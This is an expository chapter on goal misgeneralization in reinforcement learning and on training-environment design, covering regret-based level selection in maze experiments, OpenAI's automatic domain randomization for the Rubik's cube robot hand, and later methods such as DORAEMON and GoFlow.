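In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent's own behaviour created the unfamiliar situation. The agent moves around a grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

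Shah and colleagues trained agents in episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes. In longer episodes, agents often destroy every monster, after which shields are useless. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

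Episode length mattered because only the longer episodes included time without monsters. Episodes of 100 steps included enough of this time that doubling their length made almost no difference. A designer might well choose episode length to save computing time, without thinking of it as a feature of the environment.

The short episodes did contain evidence about the intended goal, since the agents ate some apples and were never rewarded for picking up a shield. In the test, these agents collected more shields than the agents trained on 200 steps, but did not pursue shields exclusively. A learned goal can therefore be partly right, which a rule with a single switching point does not allow for.

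### How small a share is too small

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of rare levels more systematically. They compared the intended goal with a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to the same behaviour in most training levels. A level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose a substantial amount of the intended reward. They built three mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which agents stopped learning the proxy goal under ordinary domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution.

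| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

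The agents received each maze as a grid of yes-or-no values, with a separate layer marking the cheese's position, so poor perception cannot explain these figures. An ideal learner with perfect perception would need only a tiny share of distinguishing levels to learn the goal.

Real training doesn't fully maximize reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can therefore accept a policy that pursues a proxy and does badly in deployment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average, like the window policy with its one exceptional kitchen in a thousand. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible average, it can accept this one whenever α ≤ ε. If a share β of deployment levels is distinguishing and the policy loses more than *C* in each of them, its average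 loss in deployment is more than β*C*. With α = 0.5%, ε = 1%, β = 100% and *C* = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.005 of a possible 1 on average in training, but more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem doesn't show that training will end with such a policy, only that it may.

Training for longer should reduce ε, and in the dish maze it helped a little. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement.

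The share of distinguishing levels needed also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In the main experiment, the dish appeared in six identical layers of the grid and the cheese in only one. The extra layers added no information but made the dish easier to learn. With a single layer for the dish, ordinary randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare.

The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, first to reach one object in a maze and then to reach another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new features. Swapping the two stages could significantly change the final preferences. Brown and Young predicted these preferences well with a simple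 model that represents an agent's values by a few numbers and simulates how each stage changes them. They did not test randomization added late in training, but their results suggest that it could work less well than the same amount from the start.

### Choosing levels by regret

Designers who know that the cheese is always in the corner can simply move it more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method for designers who do not know which of their levels are distinguishing. It selects levels by regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy for a level would earn and the reward that the current policy earns:

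Regret(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ).

Here θ is a level and *V* the expected reward in it, with a small deduction for every step taken.

Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner. If the cheese is there, the mouse does as well as possible and its regret is 0. If the cheese is 20 steps away in another part of the maze, the best policy earns about 0.98 and the mouse earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. If walls block every route to the cheese, no policy can earn anything, so the mouse's regret is 0.

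The blocked maze shows why selecting the levels with the lowest reward would not work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this. For most training distributions, about 80% of the selected corner-maze levels were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of the levels that normally have the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

Training by minimax regret is a game between the agent and an adversary, which is a program that chooses the distribution of levels, Λ. The adversary tries to make the agent's expected regret as large as possible, and the agent tries to make it as small as possible:

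min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>Λ</sub> E<sub>θ ∼ Λ</sub> [ Regret(π; θ) ].

In unsupervised environment design, a program selects or builds the training levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case where the program rates all levels equally and so picks them at random.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels from the designers' generator, lets the agent play them without learning, estimates the regret in each, and stores the levels with the highest estimates. The agent learns only from stored levels, and the program updates their regret estimates as the agent improves. The second adversary, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's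 starting point, and keeps the altered versions that have high regret.

Suppose that 1% of the generator's levels have the cheese away from the corner, and that the mouse already reaches the corner reliably. Ordinary randomization would keep using these levels 1% of the time. If the adversary examines 100,000 levels, about 1,000 will have the cheese elsewhere. Most of these have high regret, while almost all the others have regret close to 0. The 1,000 levels therefore go into the store and make up nearly a quarter of it. Once the mouse learns to look for the cheese, regret on these levels falls and the adversary selects others.

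### The guarantee

For an ideal adversary, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment. Unlike the result for ordinary randomization, this does not depend on how rare the distinguishing levels are in training. The proof is short:

1. The adversary may choose any distribution over the available levels, including the deployment distribution. The policy's regret in deployment therefore cannot exceed its worst-case regret.
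2. If the agent can see everything relevant about the level, some policy acts optimally in every level. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore 0.
3. The policy's worst-case regret is then at most ε, and so is the reward it loses in deployment.

They also prove the converse, that any policy that comes within ε of the best reward under every distribution of these levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The guarantee worsens only gradually if the adversary is slightly less than ideal. However, it requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels, where designers may have checked it least.

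The second step fails when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose that in some levels the reward is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent has time to open only one. The best policy for each level opens the right door, but an agent that has to guess will be wrong half the time. Its regret cannot fall below 0.5, so the adversary may keep choosing these levels although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. The agent then has no incentive to reduce a regret of 0.3 in other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues) showed experimentally that a minimax-regret adversary can make learning stall too early, and proposed a stricter objective under which learning continues.

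### Where the adversaries succeeded and failed

The adversary has to estimate regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimates. For the first, they computed the best possible reward exactly by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is feasible only in such simple games. For the second, which is more practical, they used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level.

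In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact calculation worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train (roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese mazes) because the agent also had to play levels only to estimate its regret.

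With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomization in the keys-and-chests maze. The distinguishing levels there have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to score highly by chance. If it has never done well in a level, its best score so far is low, which makes the estimate of what it could still gain too low. ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have worsened the problem by letting it follow these misleading estimates further. In the corner maze, even some of the more successful agents failed to get the cheese in particular positions.

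These methods generally have difficulty estimating regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, in *No Regrets*, found that the common approximations do not correlate with actual regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain that these approximations tend to favour levels that the agent already solves often. They study mazes with a key and a locked door, but the agent can walk around the door in most random mazes, so only a few require the key. In large mazes, methods that rely on a random generator to produce the useful levels fail because such levels are too rare.

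Mead and colleagues propose two changes. The first is an estimate that gives a level a high score when the agent expects much less reward at the end of an episode than it did at its most optimistic point. The second is a generator trained to build the maze as the agent explores it, so that it gets feedback on each part as well as on the finished maze. Together these changes outperformed existing methods, especially in larger mazes. The experiments measured whether agents could solve the mazes, not which goals they had learned. The estimate might still be useful for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that expects a reward in the corner and finds none would show this kind of drop.

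Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible levels. This could exclude the levels the agent most needs, because a mouse that always goes to the corner may never have found the cheese elsewhere. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* selects levels by "learnability", which has the same weakness. If *p* is the agent's success rate, learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. In CoinRun, where Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected the coin 59% of the time, mostly by accident, the score would be 0.24 out of a maximum of 0.25. Levels with a misplaced coin would rank near the top, but levels with misplaced cheese would rank at the bottom if the mouse never found it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their work in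 2025, nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

### Levels the generator cannot make

An adversary can choose only among the levels that the designers' generator and editing rules can produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not cheese. When none of the generator's levels were distinguishing, ACCEL had none to select and the agents learned the proxy goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added an editing rule that could move the cheese, ACCEL found distinguishing levels and prevented the failure, even though the generator still produced none.

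Varying the cheese's position over only part of the maze sometimes helps. In another version of the corner maze, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Agents trained with ordinary randomization scored poorly in the full maze, whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods selected the distinguishing levels more often, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

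The household robot that carries cups to the window has no regret in any of its training kitchens, so regret gives the adversary no basis for choosing among them. The guarantee does not help either, because it covers only deployment distributions made up of levels the adversary could have chosen. If the template moved the window in even one kitchen in 10,000, an adversary with good regret estimates could find those kitchens, even if no one had suspected that the window mattered. Minimax regret can therefore make up for too little variation only in features that the template already allows to vary.

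Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety, because designers often fail to do so even in image classification. They suggest taking features that stay fixed in training, varying them in a test, and measuring what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization.

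## Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's cube hand

A regret-based adversary chooses among the variations that a template allows, but someone still has to decide how far each feature may vary. In 2018, OpenAI's researchers set these ranges manually for *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. They trained a policy to rotate a block with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered robot hand driven by tendons. They centred many of the simulator's parameters on measurements of the real hand and chose a range around each. The block's dimensions varied by up to 5% in either direction, friction by up to 30%, and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50%. On the real hand, the policy averaged 18.8 consecutive rotations over ten trials, each capped at 50.

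Finding randomization ranges that worked took the OpenAI team months. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a tight loop in which the team adjusted the randomization in simulation and checked the result on the robot. By 2019 they had extended the rubber on the fingertips, fitted a larger pulley in the wrist and recalibrated the simulator. When they ran the 2018 policy again, it did worse than before, averaging 4.0 rotations. Because the policy was unchanged, the new simulator cannot explain its decline on the real hand. The remaining explanations are the changes to the physical set-up and, with only ten trials each time, some bad luck. A new policy trained in the new simulator with the 2018 ranges did no better, averaging 2.7 rotations.

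The team used automatic domain randomization (ADR) to avoid another round of tuning. ADR starts from a single simulated environment and widens each parameter's range as long as the policy performs adequately at the edge of that range.

### How ADR moves a range

ADR treats the simulator's parameters as a list of *d* numbers, λ = (λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>*d*</sub>), and draws each from its own uniform range, independently of the others:

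λ<sub>*i*</sub> ~ U(φ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>L</sup>, φ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>H</sup>).

For policy training, the lower bound φ<sup>L</sup> and upper bound φ<sup>H</sup> both start at the value calibrated for the real hand, so nothing varies at first. The program then repeats the following steps.

1. With probability 1/2, it draws an ordinary environment from the current ranges and uses the episode only for training.
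2. Otherwise it picks one parameter at random, picks one of its two bounds, and sets the parameter exactly to that bound. It draws all the other parameters as usual. Akkaya and colleagues call this boundary sampling.
3. It runs the policy in this environment, counts the successes (such as completed rotations) and adds the count to a performance buffer that belongs to the chosen bound.
4. Once the buffer holds 240 counts, the program averages them and empties the buffer. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the bound outwards by a fixed step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the bound inwards by the same step. In between, it leaves the bound where it is.

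The gap between the two thresholds keeps a bound from moving back and forth with every small change in performance. Episodes from boundary sampling are also used to train the policy, so it trains at the edges of the randomization ranges more often than it would under uniform sampling.

The table shows a few updates for gravity, in m/s². All the numbers except the starting value of 9.8 are illustrative, including the averages and the step of 0.1.

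| Bound tested | Average successes | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, at 9.8 | 27 | 9.8 to 9.9 |
| Lower, at 9.8 | 24 | 9.7 to 9.9 |
| Upper, at 9.9 | 16 | 9.7 to 9.9 |
| Upper, at 9.9 (after more training) | 21 | 9.7 to 10.0 |
| Upper, at 10.0 | 9 | 9.7 to 9.9 |

By the end of the real training run, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s². Gravity doesn't vary this much on Earth, but a policy that can handle this range has some margin for other errors in the simulated forces.

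The simulator randomizes gravity by adding a vector in a random direction to normal gravity, and ADR controls the vector's length. A vector of about 4 m/s² produces the extremes of roughly 6 m/s² when it points up and 14 m/s² when it points down. When it points sideways, it tilts the direction of gravity by about 22 degrees, much as if someone had tilted the hand. In 2018, the random change along each axis was typically 0.4 m/s², a tenth as much.

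ADR's parameters are abstract numbers that a formula converts into physical quantities. The block's size, for example, is its default size times e<sup>0.15λ</sup>, where λ is the parameter. Each update moves a bound by a fixed step of 0.02, which changes the block's edge length at that bound by about 0.3%. The final range was 46 to 64 mm, a width of 2.2 in ADR's units, or 110 steps outwards from a single point. The manually set range of 5% either way is less than a third as wide.

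To compare whole distributions, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithm of the widths and call the result the ADR entropy:

*H* = (1/*d*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log(φ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>H</sup> − φ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>L</sup>).

The entropy is measured in nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A range of width 1 contributes 0, a wider range contributes a positive number, and a narrower range contributes a negative number. The size range, which has a width of 2.2, contributes 0.79. The geometric mean of the widths is e<sup>*H*</sup>, so a distribution with an entropy of 0.393 has ranges that average about 1.5 units wide.

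Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether widening the ranges gradually matters, or only the final ranges. They took the ranges ADR had reached at four points in training and trained new policies from scratch with each set held fixed. In simulation, the policy trained with ADR improved faster than all four, and training took longer with wider fixed ranges. They suspect that with wide enough ranges and a hard enough task, a new policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

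### Results on the block

The team trained several policies to turn the block and gave each ten trials on the real hand. The policies labelled small, medium and large are snapshots from one training run. The two larger ones come from much longer runs on more hardware. The simulated test used the 2018 ranges for every policy. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
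|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranges | 13.78 days | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1.0 |
| ADR, small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2.0 |
| ADR, large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | not given | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | not given | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42.0 |

The policies that averaged 2.7 and 32.0 were trained with different amounts of compute, so the fair comparison for the first is the large ADR policy, which averaged 13.3. Those two trained for the same time on the same hardware, with the same settings except for the distribution of environments. Ten trials is a small sample, but the difference between 2.7 and 13.3 is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

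In simulation, the policy trained with the 2018 ranges scored slightly higher than the large ADR policy. It had an advantage because the test used exactly the environments it had trained on. Anyone choosing by that score would have picked the policy that failed on the robot.

The manual ranges were also at a disadvantage because nobody had retuned them for the new hardware. In 2018, with tuned ranges, the hand had averaged 18.8, more than either the large or the XL policy. The experiment therefore shows that ADR can replace months of tuning and, with far more training, can produce a better policy than the tuned ranges did. It doesn't show that ADR outperforms well-tuned ranges with the same amount of training. The XXL policy was also unreliable. Four of its ten trials reached the limit of 50, but four others ended at 13 or fewer.

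Results from the small, medium and large snapshots suggest that wider ranges improve transfer, but the later snapshots had also trained for longer. Akkaya and colleagues can partly separate the two effects because the policy with the 2018 ranges trained for as long as the large snapshot and still failed.

### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to turn than a block because its faces move, and if one face is slightly out of line, the faces next to it lock. Akkaya and colleagues built a simulated cube from 26 small bodies and calibrated it only roughly, intending it as a starting point for randomization.

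An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the sequence of moves that would solve the puzzle, and the neural network only had to carry them out with a single hand. Each move was either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face.

In each test trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns, which also required 17 flips. A full scramble therefore took 43 successes in a row, and Akkaya and colleagues counted 22 as half. Applying the scramble is as hard as solving the cube from it, and it saves the researchers from scrambling the cube correctly before every trial. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move or reached 50 successes.

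In most tests, cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, while sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. The team started with a commercial Bluetooth cube that registered only quarter turns and rebuilt its electronics to measure angles to within about 5 degrees. The test in the last row of the table used cameras alone, with a corner cut from each centre sticker of an ordinary cube so that the cameras could also detect the face angles.

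| Policy | Face angles from | Mean successes | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranges, 2 weeks | sensors | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | sensors | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL, months | sensors | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL, months | sensors | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL, months | cameras | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 20% | 0% |

Only the policies in the first two rows were trained with equal computing power, and their results differ by just two successes. With ten trials each, that is weak evidence that ADR helped on this task within two weeks. The increase to 26.8 came after several months of training at four times the scale, during which the team also changed the network, the simulator and the ADR algorithm. Over that period the cube policies accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Wide ranges may well have made such long training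 worthwhile, since ADR kept supplying difficult environments. But no policy with manual ranges was trained for months, so the size of ADR's own contribution is unknown.

The success rates are also imprecise. A rate of 20% means two trials out of ten, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. One other trial ended after 42 successes, one short of a full scramble, and another ended one short of a half scramble.

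### What the cameras needed

Akkaya and colleagues separately trained the network that located the cube from camera images, using only simulated ones. This let them measure the effect of visual randomization without involving the hand. They trained one version with manually chosen randomization ranges and one with no randomization.

| Measurement | Randomized: simulated images | Randomized: real images | Not randomized: simulated images | Not randomized: real images |
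|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation error | 6.52° | 7.81° | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Position error | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |
| Error in angle of top face | 11.95° | 15.92° | 8.56° | 85.33° |

Without randomization, the network estimated the cube's orientation more accurately on simulated images, but on real images it did no better than random guessing, which is off by about 126° on average. Its estimates of the top face's angle there were hardly better than random guesses, which are off by 90° on average.

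ADR improved the vision model only slightly over manual randomization. In vision training, ADR widens a range when at least 70% of the images at its edge meet the target accuracy, and narrows it when 30% or fewer do. After about the same training time, orientation error on real images was 7.48° with ADR and 7.81° with manual randomization, and top-face error was 13.83° with ADR and 15.92° with manual randomization. Most of the benefit came from randomizing the images at all, and the ranges people first chose were already nearly good enough.

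### Adaptation through memory

Like the best policy from 2018, the 2019 policies had a memory that let them adapt to the physics they encountered. They used a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each moment to the next. The network's weights stay fixed while it runs on the robot, but the hidden state changes and can store information about the cube from the last few seconds.

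Akkaya and colleagues suspected that ADR encourages a policy to learn about the physics of its surroundings while it is being used, although nobody programmed it to. They call this emergent meta-learning. If training includes more environments than the network can memorize separate solutions for, the network does better to learn a general way of identifying the environment.

OpenAI looked for signs that the policy was learning within a trial by timing cube flips in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones about 4. These averages include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, failures would have removed the hardest environments early, and the average time would have fallen even if the policy had learned nothing.

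They then interfered after the 10th and 30th flips. When they erased the policy's hidden state, the next flip took longer, and then the times came down again. When they redrew all the physical parameters, flips also slowed down, and the policy failed more often than after an erasure, probably because it was still acting on what it had stored about the old physics. When they disabled a random finger joint, failures jumped and then gradually subsided. But performance never quite reached that of trials in which the joint had been disabled from the start, so some of what the policy had stored may have been hard to revise.

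In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the policy's hidden state whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than chance. Within seconds it was right about the cube's size more than 80% of the time, but for the Rubik's cube policy it was right about mass only 50–60% of the time. The hidden state held more information about mass in the policy for the plain block, which tosses the block to turn it, making mass more relevant.

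The probe was also more accurate on policies trained with wider ranges. After 4.8 seconds, it was right about block size 68% of the time for the small ADR policy, 75% for the medium, 79% for the large and 83% for the XL. ADR is not necessary for this, however, since a probe of the 2018 policy, which trained with hand-set ranges, had already reached 80%. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The erasure experiment is better evidence that the policy uses its memory, because performance dropped when the memory was erased.

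In the best-known demonstrations, the team put a rubber glove on the real hand, strapped some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these disturbances, but it still completed several flips and face rotations in each case. Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes or compare the policy with others in these tests, so the results show that it could continue, but not how much worse it performed or whether ADR was the reason it could continue.

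Most of these disturbances change how the cube responds to the fingers. A glove, for example, changes how the surface slips or sticks, and the policy can detect this from the cube's movements. Memory helps much less with a misleading cue. When the household robot carries a cup to the window above the desk, its wheels and gripper respond as they always have, so nothing it has observed would prompt it to behave differently.

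### The argument over the publicity

OpenAI announced the work in October 2019 under a title about solving a Rubik's cube. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI research, called the announcement misleading. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports his objections: a conventional algorithm had solved the puzzle, the success rate on the hardest scrambles was 20%, the cube contained sensors, and the researchers had not shown that the skill carried over to other objects. Marcus thought the work was impressive but suggested a title about manipulating the cube instead.

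Wojciech Zaremba, who led robotics at OpenAI, replied that the team also had weaker results without sensors in the cube, and that better vision should improve them. When Marcus wrote that the success rate on a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The ten published trials support Marcus here, since the best reached 31 of the required 43 successes. Zaremba may have been thinking of other attempts or of half scrambles, two of which the hand completed.

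The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war* reports two other reactions. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the criticism was in bad faith. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to spreading it mainly through "weapons-grade press releases". Much of the quarrel was about wording. The paper states plainly that a software library finds the moves and that the key problems are sensing and control, but someone who read only the headline could easily have believed otherwise.

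Marcus's point about other objects is the most relevant to what randomization achieved. Akkaya and colleagues trained separate policies for the block and the cube, each with its own list of parameters. The 20% success rate is less damning than it sounds, because it was for a scramble that needed 26 quarter turns, and only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements need that many. The success rate was 60% on a scramble that needed 15.

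### DORAEMON and later methods

ADR uses a lot of data to move its bounds. A simulator with 30 parameters has 60 bounds, so filling every buffer once takes 60 × 240 = 14,400 boundary episodes, after which each bound has moved by at most one small step. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) object that each boundary episode provides information about only one bound, and that spending half of the episodes at the edges biases what the policy practises.

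Their alternative, DORAEMON, adjusts the entire distribution at once. It looks for the distribution ν with the highest entropy at which the policy still succeeds often enough:

max<sub>ν</sub> *H*(ν) subject to *P*(success) ≥ α.

DORAEMON uses an α of 0.5, so the distribution keeps widening as long as the policy succeeds in at least half of the sampled environments. To predict the success rate under a new distribution, DORAEMON reweights episodes it has already collected. If the new distribution would produce heavy boxes twice as often, each recorded episode with a heavy box counts double. Another constraint keeps each new distribution close to the last one, where these estimates are most reliable. If the success rate still falls below α, DORAEMON moves to a nearby distribution with a higher estimated rate.

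A cart on a slope shows why the distribution should stop spreading at some point. The cart has to hold its position, but its motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, so no policy can hold it on a slope steeper than 30°. Sampling every slope up to vertical would waste much of the training on impossible cases. DORAEMON spread the distribution until the impossible slopes brought the success rate down to α, and the policy learned to hold the cart on every slope where the motor was strong enough.

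Tiboni and colleagues compared the methods on a robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target without knowing where the box's centre of mass was. They randomized 17 parameters. LSDR, one of the alternatives, fits a bell-shaped distribution, aiming to do well across a reference range that the designers supply.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm (30 attempts) |
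|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Wide, fixed ranges | 0.02% | 0% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| ADR | 30% | 27% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

DORAEMON succeeded 18 times and ADR 8, a difference chance would rarely produce. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR on the real arm, 18 to 14, could easily be luck, although the simulated results also favor DORAEMON. Tiboni and colleagues think ADR did badly because its ranges grew too slowly. If so, the comparison is better evidence of what ADR achieves with limited training than of what it could achieve with OpenAI's months of training. On two of six simulated benchmark tasks, DORAEMON's policies got worse late in training, probably because the distribution had spread into environments that were too hard, so the researchers had to keep the best earlier version of each policy.

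*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies DORAEMON outside robotics, to a policy that controls the shape of laser pulses. DORAEMON performed about as well as uniform ranges that the researchers had tuned by hand, so its main benefit is avoiding that tuning.

ADR and DORAEMON both treat every parameter separately. ADR's distribution is always a box, so the friction range is the same whatever the object's weight. But a robot may be able to hold a heavy object or a slippery one and not an object that is both, so a box has to leave out some feasible combinations or include some infeasible ones. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the box with a distribution that a neural network learns. The method, GoFlow, can exclude heavy, slippery objects while keeping the rest, and it can represent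 several separate regions. It adjusts the distribution to increase the sum of expected reward and entropy, with a penalty for changing too fast.

Curtis and colleagues measured coverage, the share of environments within the designers' bounds in which the policy exceeds a set reward. GoFlow matched or beat ADR, LSDR and DORAEMON on all their simulated tasks, and it transferred better to a real arm that inserts gears. It did particularly well when the feasible region was irregular or away from the centre, where ADR starts. The researchers chose wide bounds to bring out such cases, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary ones. GoFlow's training was also less stable. The learned distribution also records the conditions under which the policy is likely to work. In a gear assembly task, the robot compared its uncertainty about a gear's position with those conditions and moved the camera closer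 when the uncertainty was too high to proceed.

Much current work uses simpler rules. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a widely available robot simulator that includes ADR as a configurable option, with ready-made settings for robot hands. *DexFormer* (2026) uses ADR to increase sensor noise and changes in gravity as a grasping policy improves. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses it for a task similar to OpenAI's block task and still reports progress in nats per dimension. In that experiment, a policy trained with a better method of exploring finger movements moved through the widening ranges sooner, so ADR also served as a measure of how fast a policy was learning.

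Other recent systems tie all the ranges to a single measure of progress. In *LUCID* (2026), each simulated environment has a difficulty from 0 to 10, which rises after a success and falls after a failure. The average difficulty sets all the adaptive ranges. This method needs no separate buffer for each bound, but it cannot detect when a policy handles one parameter well and another badly.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) starts with unrealistically high friction, which makes objects easy to hold, and lowers it towards realistic values. Every ten control steps, the curriculum advances by 1/2048 if the policy completes more than 55% of its goals and moves back by the same amount if it completes fewer than 54%. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) instead raises gravity from zero to its normal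 value over the first 130,000 steps, regardless of how well the policy performs.

In these simpler schemes, designers often fix the final ranges in advance. *ADEPT* (2026), for example, lets an object's mass vary between 0.5 and 3 times its nominal value, and the policy's success rate determines only when training reaches the upper end. People therefore still choose the extent of the randomization, which OpenAI had set out to automate.

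### What designers still choose

*Physical AI* describes ADR as automating part of the design of the randomization, but people still do much of the design themselves. Akkaya and colleagues chose which parameters to include, wrote the formula that turns each abstract number into a physical quantity, set the two thresholds, defined success and capped every bound at 4 units. Designers who use DORAEMON or GoFlow also start with a list of parameters and a definition of success.

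Researchers changed the list of randomized parameters by hand. The 2019 system randomizes rolling friction, which the 2018 system did not, but ADR could widen that range only after someone had added the parameter. The team also rebuilt the simulated finger tendons after finding that the real hand moved differently from the simulated one, a difference that no existing parameter range could have corrected.

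Designers can't use ADR's entropy to detect a missing parameter, because it averages the logarithms of the range widths of only the parameters they listed. A feature that never varies has a range of zero width, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so designers have to leave constant features out of the average to get a usable number. Entropy can therefore rise throughout training while an unlisted feature stays constant.

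The same would happen in the simulated kitchens if the company applied ADR to wall colour, floor friction and cup weight. The robot that follows the window would score well at every edge of these ranges, so ADR would keep widening them while the window stayed over the sink.

If someone added the window's position to the list, ADR would start with the window over the sink and move it away in small steps. A robot that relies on the window would begin to miss the sink, and its score at the edge of the range would fall. ADR would then stop widening the range, or narrow it, until the robot improved. A regret-based adversary would instead select more of the kitchens where the robot fails. Small steps might be enough to teach the robot about the sink, but the maze experiments give reason for doubt, because the mice kept relying on location until the cheese had moved quite far. Even if they weren't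 enough, the designers would notice that one range had stayed narrow while the others grew, and could look for the cause.

OpenAI's experiments tested how well the policy could reach given goals under unfamiliar physics, so they don't settle how ADR affects the goals that agents learn. The policy received each goal as an input, either a target orientation or a face to turn, and OpenAI scored each trial only by how many of these goals the policy reached.

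Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that ADR cannot randomize effects missing from the simulator. They therefore also disturbed the simulated hand and cube with forces generated by randomly initialized networks. ADR could adjust the strength of these forces without anyone specifying which real effect they represented.

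## What a learner does with features nobody varied

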